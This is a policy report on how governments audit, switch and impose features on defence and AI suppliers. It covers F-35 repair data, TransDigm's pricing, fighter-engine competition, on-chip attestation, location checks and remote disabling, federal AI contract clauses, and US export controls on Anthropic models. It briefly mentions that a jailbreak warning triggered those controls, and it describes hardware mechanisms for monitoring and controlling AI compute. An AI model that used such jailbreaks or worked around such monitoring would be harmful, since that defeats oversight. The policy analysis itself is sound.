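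GAO told the Pentagon in 2014 to work out which F-35 data it owned, which it needed and what the rest would cost. The Pentagon agreed, but the programme did not publish an intellectual property strategy until July 2025, and GAO still does not consider the recommendation fully implemented. The programme's new recovery plan, for which it wants an extra $13.7 billion, does not deal with the problem either. By March 2026 the Pentagon had carried out 14 of the 46 recommendations GAO had made on the F-35 since 2014. This is what one would expect if an independent overseer's complaints achieve little when the buyer has no other supplier. The Pentagon's priorities are another explanation, since it chose to spend on new aircraft before paying for the means to repair them.

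### Auditing a sole supplier's prices

A buyer with only one bidder has no other bids to compare, so it needs to know what the product costs to make. The Truth in Negotiations Act requires a company to give the Pentagon its cost data for a large contract and to certify that the data are accurate, complete and current. In 2018 Congress raised the contract size at which this rule applies from $750,000 to $2 million. The rule does not apply to commercial products or where there is adequate competition. On smaller contracts an official may ask for uncertified cost data, but the company may refuse.

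TransDigm buys companies that make specialised aircraft parts, especially parts that nobody else makes, and charges what customers are willing to pay. The Pentagon's inspector general examined its prices twice, in *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) and *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021).

| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2015 to January 2017 | January 2017 to June 2019 |
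| Sample | 47 parts on 113 contracts | 107 parts on 153 contracts |
| Value of the sample | $29.7 million | $38.3 million |
| Excess profit | $16.1 million | At least $20.8 million |
| Contracts on which officials asked for cost data | 16 | 27 |
| Contracts on which TransDigm refused | 15 | 25 |

The auditors counted any profit above 15% of a part's cost as excess:

excess profit = price − (1.15 × cost)

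A part that cost $1,000 to make and sold for $4,000 would therefore yield an excess profit of $2,850. In the second audit's most extreme case, the excess was 3,851% of the cost, so the Pentagon paid almost 40 times what the part cost to make.

The audit power failed mainly because it did not cover small orders. More than 95% of the contracts TransDigm won from January 2017 to June 2019 were below the threshold, and these small contracts accounted for about 47% of the money. Officials usually compared the asking price with what the Pentagon had paid before, but the earlier price was often inflated too. In January 2018 one official approved the price of a hose coupling because it had not changed since the previous May, although the excess profit was about 1,700% of the part's cost. Even competitive bids could mislead, because some rival bidders planned to buy the part from TransDigm and resell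 it. In the second audit, officials told the auditors that they had paid TransDigm's asking price on 15 of the contracts because they needed the parts urgently.

Cost data do not guarantee a low price. In the first audit, the only contract with a reasonable profit was the only one for which the official had received cost data. But in the second audit, TransDigm supplied some data for two parts and still made an excess profit of 202% on one and 33% on the other. It gave the officials less detailed data than it later gave the auditors. An official who knows that a price is too high may still have to pay it if no other company makes the part.

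TransDigm replied that its net profit margin, which averaged 15.9% from 2016 to 2020, was in line with the rest of its industry. Most of its companies do not record costs for each part. The 15% benchmark is also debatable, because the auditors took it from a limit on fees for research contracts, and the sample included none. Congress had requested the second audit for contracts in two price ranges, so the results do not cover all of TransDigm's sales. A more generous benchmark would reduce the totals, but a price of 40 times cost would still be hard to justify.

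The inspector general eventually obtained cost data for 152 of the 153 contracts in the second audit, far more than the purchasing officials had. The Pentagon had already paid by then, so the auditors could only recommend that it ask for a voluntary refund. TransDigm repaid the $16.1 million from the first audit, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm*, and the Pentagon then asked for a second refund. At a U.S. House hearing in January 2022, the committee's chair complained that the company had not changed its behaviour. The second audit is weak evidence for that complaint, because most of the period it covers was before the first audit was published in February 2019.

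The rule on certified cost data would normally exempt accelerators and cloud services because they are commercial products. A public buyer can instead find out what private customers pay, which is harder for a part that fits only one old military aircraft. But that comparison would not reveal a high profit margin built into every customer's price, and large customers often keep their discounts secret. An audit rule for AI could fail in the same way as the cost data rule if it covered only large or custom-made systems, because it would miss a chatbot that a department added to an existing software licence for a few thousand pounds.

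### The fighter-engine competition

In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. Its F100 engine was powerful but sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in the air. Congress held hearings on the faults in 1979. That year the government began paying General Electric (GE) to develop a rival, the F110, from an engine GE had designed for the B-1 bomber. In 1983 the Air Force began making the two companies compete every year for shares of its engine order, a contest later known as the "Great Engine War".

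In the first round, GE won the order for F-16 engines and Pratt won the order for F-15 engines. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* found that the two offers were comparable if one company received the whole order, but that GE's was better for a divided order, mainly because of its warranty. The Air Force divided the order, even though this cost more than giving all of it to either company, because it expected cheaper engines in later rounds, more responsive suppliers and more factory capacity in a war.

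The later results were good, though it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from competition:

- Price: GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reports that competition in past engine programmes, including the F-16's, brought savings of up to 20% over an engine's life. These figures rest partly on projections that the Air Force made from the first four years, as GAO noted in 2010.
- Reliability: a 1990 chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability* rates the competing engines as twice as good as the original F100 in reliability and ease of maintenance.
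- Bargaining power: the Air Force could move orders from one company to the other. Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business* reported that in fiscal year 1990 Pratt won 138 engines and GE 93. For the more powerful versions, Pratt's contract came to about $2.15 million an engine and GE's to about $2.35 million.

Both companies were selling improved versions of engines they already had. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a RAND study (Camm and Glennan, 1993), gives the low technical risk of this approach as one reason for the programme's exceptional success. The Air Force might therefore have got some of the extra reliability from Pratt alone. It received its first F-16 with a GE engine in July 1986, about two and a half years after the first award. A completely new design could hardly have been ready so soon.

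### Cancelling the F-35's second engine

Congress wanted the same kind of contest for the F-35. Pratt was already developing the F135 engine, so the Pentagon also paid GE and Rolls-Royce to develop the F136, which had to fit the same aircraft. From its 2007 budget onwards, the Pentagon repeatedly tried to cancel the second engine, but Congress kept restoring the money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine* (2009) records.

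In 2007, GAO estimated that developing, buying and maintaining Pratt's engine alone would cost another $53.4 billion. A second engine, the F136, would add $3.6 billion if the companies split the orders 70/30 and $4.5 billion if they split them equally. About $1.4 billion of the added cost was for finishing the F136's development. Most of the rest came from dividing production, because a factory usually makes engines more cheaply as it gains experience, and each factory would gain less experience if it made only some of the engines.

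GAO calculated that competition would have to cut costs by 10.3% to 12.3% to pay for itself. This is higher than the 6.7% to 8.4% found by dividing the extra cost by $53.4 billion, partly because the government would pay for the second engine early and receive many of the savings decades later, when they are worth less in today's money. The earlier competitions suggested that savings of this size were plausible.

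The Pentagon did not expect any net saving, thought relying on one engine carried little military risk, and wanted the money for other things. A single supplier would also make later changes to the aircraft simpler to design. In 1998 and 2002, the Pentagon's own advisers had recommended keeping the second engine, but they too expected only marginal savings and gave more weight to responsive contractors and aircraft that were ready to fly. GAO objected that the Pentagon had counted sunk costs and left out possible savings on maintenance.

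Congress ended the funding in 2011 and the Pentagon cancelled the contract. Pratt was late delivering all 123 engines due in 2024 because of production and supply problems, and the programme had no other engine to buy. That is a disadvantage of the decision, but it does not prove the decision was wrong, because a second manufacturer might have faced the same shortages.

Private customers already support both NVIDIA and AMD, which helps a government that wants a second accelerator maker. But the government cannot threaten either company as the Air Force could threaten Pratt. It also has less time to recover the cost of adapting its software to a second chip, because a laboratory usually replaces a supercomputer within ten years, while the savings on a fighter engine accumulate over decades.

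Buying AI models is more like the engine contest, because a department can divide its work among several suppliers and change the shares each year. GE's main advantage in the first round was its warranty, so model suppliers might also compete on logs and inspection rights if departments gave those terms enough weight.

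## Can a government require safety features from chip and model makers?

General Electric offered the Air Force a strong warranty because it wanted the engine order. Makers of accelerators and AI models sell mainly to private customers, so a government that wants an extra safety feature has less leverage as a buyer. It can also require the feature by law. In 2026 the United States used both kinds of pressure.

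### Features a chip could have

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI chips on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a working version exists, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" otherwise. Ansari based the ratings on published studies and did not test any chips. The table covers the features that matter most to public buyers and what NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation accelerator, already contains.

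| Feature | Maturity | On the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | In commercial use | Yes |
| Attestation | Near-term for ordinary use; requires R&D to resist a hostile state | Yes, for cloud security |
| Location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | A secure area that could run the check |
| Usage records kept by a cloud provider | Currently deployable | Does not depend on the chip |
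| Workload metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Counters meant for debugging |
| Remote disabling | Requires R&D; politically speculative | None, according to NVIDIA |

A chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and with attestation it also reports which firmware it is running. The H100 holds a secret key that NVIDIA fused into it at the factory, and it uses keys of this kind to sign the report. An auditor who checked the signature could confirm that a public supercomputer had the approved version without reading any source code. The auditor would still not know whether that version had faults, and would be relying on NVIDIA to keep its signing keys safe. In the Exchange Online intrusion, one stolen key was enough to open government mailboxes. It is harder to prove what a program did, for example that a developer ran a particular safety test. Ansari reports that the H100's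 secure mode does not cover jobs spread over several GPUs, and the largest training runs use thousands.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip's distance from the server has an upper limit:

distance in km ≤ 300 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

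A chip that answers a server in London within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 9,200 km away. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

For billing, cloud companies already log how many accelerators each customer uses and for how long. Power use and network traffic can also indicate whether a job is AI training. In one test that Ansari cites, software using these signals was right 95% of the time, but when training is rare, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs are training, and the software is 95% accurate on both kinds of job, it will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. Nobody has systematically tested it on users who disguise their work.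 Metering on the chip would count calculations in hardware, where they should be harder to hide. By one estimate, chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years to become widespread.

A chip that can be disabled remotely would need a coded licence, renewed regularly, to keep working. In one proposal, the chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed when the licence ran out. Another design puts 10,000 small locks on each chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together, the locks would use up to 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for defences against tampering.

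How secure these features need to be depends on who might attack them. A smuggler has the chip in hand and plenty of time, and the H100's protections do not stop physical attacks. A public computing centre has little reason to attack its own chips. Signed firmware and attestation may therefore already be good enough for auditing a public machine, though they are too weak to enforce an agreement with a hostile state.

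### A bill about smuggling

American lawmakers have focused on location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before companies export them. The Senate version would give companies 180 days to comply, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or had been tampered with, and the department could add stronger protections later.

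The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the issue became more urgent the week before, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. By mid-July, congressional sources expected the Senate's annual defence bill to include the measure, but much about that bill was still undecided (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In May, the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports.

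The debate over the Chip Security Act is mainly about trade and security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that the Commerce Department could approve more exports if it could detect smuggling. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The bill would do little for public auditors, who usually know where a government's supercomputer is but need to find out what it is running.

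### What NVIDIA accepts and what it rejects

NVIDIA opposes built-in controls, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that an off-switch would create a single point of failure in chips that hospitals, air-traffic radar and supercomputers depend on. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the government's access made users distrust it. NVIDIA accepts optional software for monitoring and fault reports, provided the customer knows about it and consents.

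This is a strong argument against remote disabling, because hackers and hostile governments would try hard to control a switch that worked on most of the world's accelerators. It is weaker against location checks. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner points out that the bill would let companies carry them out through software or physical inspections. The argument hardly applies to attestation, which NVIDIA already sells. NVIDIA's control of firmware signing is also a single point of failure, but customers have accepted it.

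NVIDIA built the H100's security features for cloud companies whose customers share machines and want their data kept private. Commercial demand therefore produced the chip feature that is probably most useful to a public auditor. NVIDIA insists that monitoring require consent, but this need not be an obstacle, since a state that owns a supercomputer can order its computing centre to keep the monitoring on.

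### The federal clause for AI models

The US government has made more progress with AI models. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy through. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause would have required suppliers to summarise the steps their systems took between a question and an answer, keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, and let agencies export their data in open formats. It would also have let agencies run their own automated tests on a live system at any time.

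The same draft would also have removed safeguards. It gave agencies a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", similar to the term the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic, and prohibited refusals based on the supplier's own policies. Companies objected to many parts of the draft, and GSA revised it twice.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inside office software | Not addressed separately | Exempt in common commercial products | Covered if AI is a material feature and handles government data |
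| Foreign AI | Banned | Suppliers must use American models as far as possible | Subcontractors' fully open models exempt from foreign-control rules |
| Agency may suspend a model | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's share of removal costs after a breach | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, after a warning and a chance to fix the fault | At most 25% of the order |

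GSA issued the final clause in autumn 2026 as a class deviation, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A class deviation is a departure from an agency's normal purchasing rules that applies until the agency withdraws it or writes it into regulation. The clause took effect on 19 October, and officials may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's standard agreement and requires contractors to report material violations within 72 hours.

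Suppliers won important changes in the June draft. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it limited the government's licence to the work described in the contract and let suppliers keep source code, model weights and trade secrets to themselves. GSA kept its right to test models and the requirement that contractors report, within seven days, any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails.

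The testing right is valuable because an agency can now rely on its contract instead of a developer's cooperation. The seven-day warning is less useful, since the supplier judges which changes are material. An agency that dislikes a change can suspend the model, but this is practical only if it has another one ready. The liability cap also leaves the agency to bear much of the cost if the supplier breaks such a clause. In the earlier example of a £100 million annual contract and a £60 million move, the supplier would owe at most £25 million on a one-year order.

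As the purchaser, the government also decides what to test. The final clause lists bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. An administration could use that power to make models safer or to make them more agreeable to itself. The March draft did not require the government to disclose its tests, so outsiders might not be able to tell which it was doing.

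### From voluntary tests to a withdrawal

A contract clause covers only the systems the government buys. For other models, the United States has relied on developers to volunteer access before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test unreleased models since 2024, and other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes mandatory approval.

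On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework through which developers could volunteer their unreleased models for review (Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The review could take up to 30 days. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the test is still valuable because any future mandatory scheme would need one.

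Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model from Americans too, probably because a public service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the controls were apparently triggered by Amazon's warning about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The article criticised the government for acting after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

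On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a few organisations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, and a week later Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but a company that had just seen Anthropic lose its products had good reason to agree to a request. The evidence that OpenAI felt threatened is circumstantial. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of approval should not become the long-term default,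 but Just Security notes that companies often accept voluntary rules for their own reasons.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing to obtain it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. If developers may not, the UK AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models.

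### Does it help to have few suppliers?

When there are few suppliers, a government's inspectors can get to know each company's systems, and one change to a shared product reaches every customer. An institute that can run six thorough tests a year could test each of three developers twice, but with thirty developers it would have to leave out 24. When Microsoft stopped charging for security logs after the 2023 intrusion, every federal agency using its audit product benefited. Fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, and Ansari thinks this concentration would make it practical to keep a register of them.

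The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos had little to do with the number of suppliers. Anthropic could cut off every user because it controlled access to the models. The Commerce Department could have obtained the same result from the smallest of thirty developers, but not from one that had released its weights, because users would already have had their own copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work in such cases, but only at the right chokepoints.

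The benefits of concentration also go mainly to the supplier's home country. Foreign customers lost access to Fable in June because of a decision by a government they had not elected. A location check that helps Washington find smuggled chips might also reveal where another state keeps its computers. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that in 2025 China's internet regulator accused NVIDIA of putting off-switches and tracking into its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied it. Ansari calls remote disabling politically speculative because it would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over everybody else's infrastructure. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable chips remotely, but nobody has worked out the details.

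Even a supplier's home government must sustain its demands for longer than the supplier can resist them. The Trump administration at first called H20 sales to China a "loophole", then allowed them in July 2025 after intense personal lobbying by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to CPO Magazine. The Chip Security Act had still not become law 14 months after its introduction. On-chip metering would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread, so a chip maker that opposed it could wait for the next president. Large suppliers have the resources to wait and to lobby in the meantime. Delay helps them less when the government already has the legal power it needs, as the Commerce Department claimed to have in June.

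Concentration also did not help anyone supervise the government. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but points out that an administration could secretly give its allies early access or hold back a competitor's model. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Without such limits, having few suppliers helps the executive branch control AI without helping Congress or the courts find out how it does so.

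### Purchasing power and legal power

A government uses purchasing power when it requires a feature in the products it buys, and legal power when it requires the feature regardless of who is buying. The results so far have come from different combinations of the two.

| Result | What produced it |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware and attestation on the H100 | Commercial demand for cloud security |
| Free Microsoft security logs | Pressure from officials and Congress after two breaches |
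| Testing rights and seven-day warnings in federal AI contracts | Purchasing power |
| Location checks on exported chips | Legal power, if Congress passes the bill |
| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos | Legal power |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | A government request, probably strengthened by the action against Anthropic |

Governments have used their purchasing power to get contract terms that cost suppliers fairly little, but it is unlikely to be enough to make a chip maker redesign its products. The $1 billion or more for Oak Ridge's two AMD machines includes private money and is spread over several years, while NVIDIA's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a single year.

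By Anthropic's estimate, the US government's combined measures against the company could cost it at least twenty times as much in 2026 as its Pentagon agreement was worth in a year. Most other governments lack comparable legal power over American suppliers and have to bargain mainly through their purchases. The European Union is an exception because it can set conditions for selling to its whole market, as it did with cloud switching fees.

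## Does domestic or "sovereign" infrastructure restore control?

A government with little legal power over American suppliers can try to rely on them less. Companies now sell governments "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and AI models, but they use the word in several senses. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma*, a 2026 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that unclear definitions are holding back policy.

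### Four meanings of "sovereign"

A system may count as sovereign because it is located in the country, because the state or a domestic company owns it, because no foreign government has legal power over its operator, or because the country can run and repair it without the supplier.

| Meaning | Power to audit | Power to switch | Power to demand features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Better: inspectors can visit the building | Little change | Little change |
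| Ownership of the machines | Better: the owner decides who may inspect them | Better for replacing the operator, not the chip maker | Slightly better: the owner can turn on features the machine already has |
| Legal jurisdiction | Better: domestic courts can order the supplier to produce evidence | Less risk of a sudden forced move, but leaving costs as much as before | Better: the legislature can require them |
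| Ability to run and repair | Better: local staff understand what they are inspecting | Much better | Much better: local staff can build some features themselves |

Location is the easiest of these to provide but does the least for oversight. Microsoft's engineers in China worked on the Pentagon's cloud through digital escorts, even though the cloud was in the United States.

Ownership can refer to the machine or to the company that made it. The owner of a machine can install monitoring software and dismiss the operator without losing the hardware, but cannot read the firmware. A state that owned the supplier could order it to hand over the source code, at least for the parts the supplier wrote itself.

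The ability to run and repair a system is the hardest form of control to obtain, and a country can lack it while having all the others. The US military's F-35s are American-built, American-owned and subject to American law, yet military mechanics cannot repair serious corrosion on them without a contractor.

### The reach of American law

Foreign governments worry that the US government could obtain their data or stop their services. The main law on data is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American prosecutors had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that it did not apply abroad. Congress passed the Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Act requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, whether it is "located within or outside of the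 United States" (quoted in Shadow AI Watch).

Under the Act, officials still need a warrant or another legal order to obtain foreign data, and a provider can challenge some orders in court. The Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt what it stores, so a ministry that keeps its own encryption keys can store records that the cloud company cannot read. This protection is harder to maintain when the cloud has to process the data, because an AI model must read a question to answer it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, but added that this had never happened.

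American sanctions can interrupt a service. In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

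Some later reports claimed that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft denies this, saying that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of "its sanctioned official" and never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. Khan could have lost his account while his colleagues kept theirs, so his disconnection is consistent with Microsoft's statement. It remains unclear from these accounts who decided to disconnect him and who carried it out. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

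Moving the court's servers from one European city to another would not have helped Khan, because Microsoft, the American company that provided his account, had to comply with the sanctions. The case provides evidence about jurisdiction but very little about auditing, since nobody was trying to inspect Microsoft's systems.

### What companies sell as sovereign

For Stanford HAI, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed the market in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. They collected public information, mostly company announcements and documents, on the main sovereignty products of NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, and reviewed a selection of smaller firms around the world. To avoid counting ordinary sales, they included projects by the five large companies only if they were explicitly framed as sovereignty projects. For NVIDIA, this meant that the company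 or an official partner had to call the project an "AI factory".

NVIDIA's AI factory is a ready-designed data centre with chips, network and software, usually run by a national telecoms company. Meinhardt and colleagues found such projects in 25 countries, and report that sovereign AI brings in roughly $30 billion, or 14% of NVIDIA's revenue. The country gets local machines and a local operator, but it would have to rewrite much of its code to move to AMD or Intel. It also needs the US government's permission to buy the chips, and American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

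OpenAI offers local access to its models. Of the 18 national projects in the survey, about half involve Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and six cover only education. A partner country can adapt the models to its language and needs but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. OpenAI can also shelve a project, as it did with Stargate in Britain.

The hyperscalers' products fall into three tiers. In the simplest, the American company still runs the cloud and adds controls, such as letting customers keep their own encryption keys. In the second, a partner-run cloud, a local firm operates the American company's technology. The third is a cloud disconnected from the provider's global network, and sometimes from the internet. Defence and intelligence agencies are its main buyers. The table compares some of these products with HammerHAI, the EU-funded machine in Stuttgart.

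| | Location | Owner | Jurisdiction | Running it without the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HammerHAI | Germany | Public bodies | German operator, American suppliers | Possible until parts or updates run out |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | EU | AWS, through German subsidiaries | German companies with an American parent | AWS's EU staff can run it separately; customers cannot |
| Bleu, which runs Microsoft Azure | France | A joint venture of French companies | French | The French staff run it, but Microsoft writes the software |
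| Disconnected cloud | Customer's premises or another secure site | Varies | Varies | Keeps working during a cut-off, but still needs new software eventually |

Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that the companies' technical controls do not remove American jurisdiction.

Smaller companies often have foreign suppliers too. Sovereign Australia AI uses NVIDIA's chips, and most firms that build models for local languages adapt American open-weight ones. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the large companies' offerings often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence, and that products covering every layer may deepen it. They recommend that governments choose products, such as open-weight models they can host themselves, that widen their options while preserving access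 to the most advanced AI.

The survey does not cover the private terms of these deals, so some governments may have better audit or exit rights than the announcements suggest. Stanford HAI has taken money from NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four researchers consults for Google. The main finding is more credible because it goes against those companies' interests, but the advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers favors them.

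### Europe's AI factories and its own suppliers

The EU's AI factories are public computing centres, unrelated to NVIDIA's product of the same name, though most of them use NVIDIA chips. Their location and ownership favour public control. A public centre can let auditors in, record who uses the machine and decide who gets time on it. US authorities could use the CLOUD Act to demand its data only if a company under American jurisdiction controlled a copy, for example after a remote repair.

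The centres have less control over repairs. HPE and NVIDIA must obey American export controls, so the US government could stop them from supplying parts or replacement chips. A rented service might stop working the same day, while the centres' machines would gradually fail or become outdated.

The planned AI gigafactories would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced accelerators each. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several of them. Private partners would pay part of the cost and expect computing time or profit in return, which raises the same questions about control as the shared machines at Oak Ridge. Few companies could supply 100,000 accelerators, and NVIDIA already dominates the European fleet. The gigafactories could therefore reduce Europe's dependence on American clouds while increasing its dependence on NVIDIA, which is also American.

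Europe is also trying to keep or create its own suppliers. In 2025 the French state agreed to buy Bull, whose supercomputers help maintain France's nuclear weapons, from the indebted technology group Atos for up to €410 million. The purchase protects Europe's only large integrator from a foreign takeover, but it does not change the components in Bull's machines. JUPITER, the fastest of them, runs on NVIDIA accelerators.

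The French company SiPearl has designed a CPU, Rhea1, for part of JUPITER. It licenses the processor's cores from Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner, and TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. As a CPU, Rhea1 cannot replace an NVIDIA accelerator. DARE, a separate EU project that began in 2025 with a budget of €240 million, is developing processors and accelerators based on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a chip carries out. Anyone may design a RISC-V chip without a licence from Arm, but Europe would still need a factory to make the most advanced ones and software to compete with CUDA.

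### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would set sovereignty rules for the cloud services that public bodies buy, using four "Union assurance levels". (These are unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed for model audits.) According to the proposal, earlier data protection enforcement had "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes", and keeping data in Europe had only partly solved the problem.

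Member states would assess the risks themselves, within a year of the law's entry into force and every two years after that. Each would list the public activities that help preserve "public order" in fields such as energy, health, defence and justice. It would assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4, based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could do. EU institutions would do the same for their own activities. The Commission would write the assessment method and could overrule a level it considered inappropriate. All other public bodies would have to use services that meet at least level 1.

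The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out what a provider must do at each level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-controlled provider | Allowed | Allowed if it can prevent foreign access, interference and disruption | Only from countries the Commission has approved | Not allowed |
| Staff | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer requires it | EU citizens | EU citizens |
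| Software supply chain | Provider discloses and supervises its subcontractors | Full list of software components; source code audits of foreign security components; a plan for replacing foreign software | Same as level 2 | Full list of components; no foreign control over how the software develops |
| Who checks | The provider, then a national authority | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Same as level 2 | Same as level 2 |

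Smaller providers would qualify for level 1 by self-declaration, without a national authority's review. Level 1 excludes providers from countries whose laws require companies to report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. This condition is probably aimed at China.

From level 2 upwards, the bill would give auditors considerably more power. A provider would have to give them access to its data and premises and answer their questions. The evidence they should request includes network diagrams and data flow maps, which FedRAMP's reviewers spent years trying to get from Microsoft. Support staff would have to work inside the EU, which would rule out an arrangement like the Pentagon's digital escorts.

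The provider would still choose and pay its auditor, as in FedRAMP. The bill reduces the conflict of interest by prohibiting fees that depend on the result. It also bars an auditor that has done a full audit of the same provider in the previous ten years, although the same firm may carry out the annual reviews. The public would see which services had passed and which had lost their status, but the bill does not require anyone to publish the audit reports. The audits would cover only the cloud service, not the safety of an AI model running on it.

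Lock-in could weaken these rules, because a public body could buy an unapproved service if no reasonable alternative existed or if following the rules would be disproportionately expensive. Bodies that depend most on their supplier would have the best case for an exception, much as FedRAMP approved GCC High partly because agencies were already using it. When a risk assessment requires a move, the bill allows at most 12 months. That deadline is realistic for email but probably not for a tax system, even with the switching rights in the EU Data Act.

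The levels do not cover hardware. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a critique for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) object that hardware and software dependencies are closely connected. Accelerators, for example, need software that their maker controls. Read literally, the level 4 rule against foreign control of software would exclude any service that relies on NVIDIA's CUDA. If auditors instead treated that software as part of the hardware, a service could reach the highest level while depending entirely on NVIDIA. The Commission would have to settle this before anyone could build a level 4 cloud for AI.

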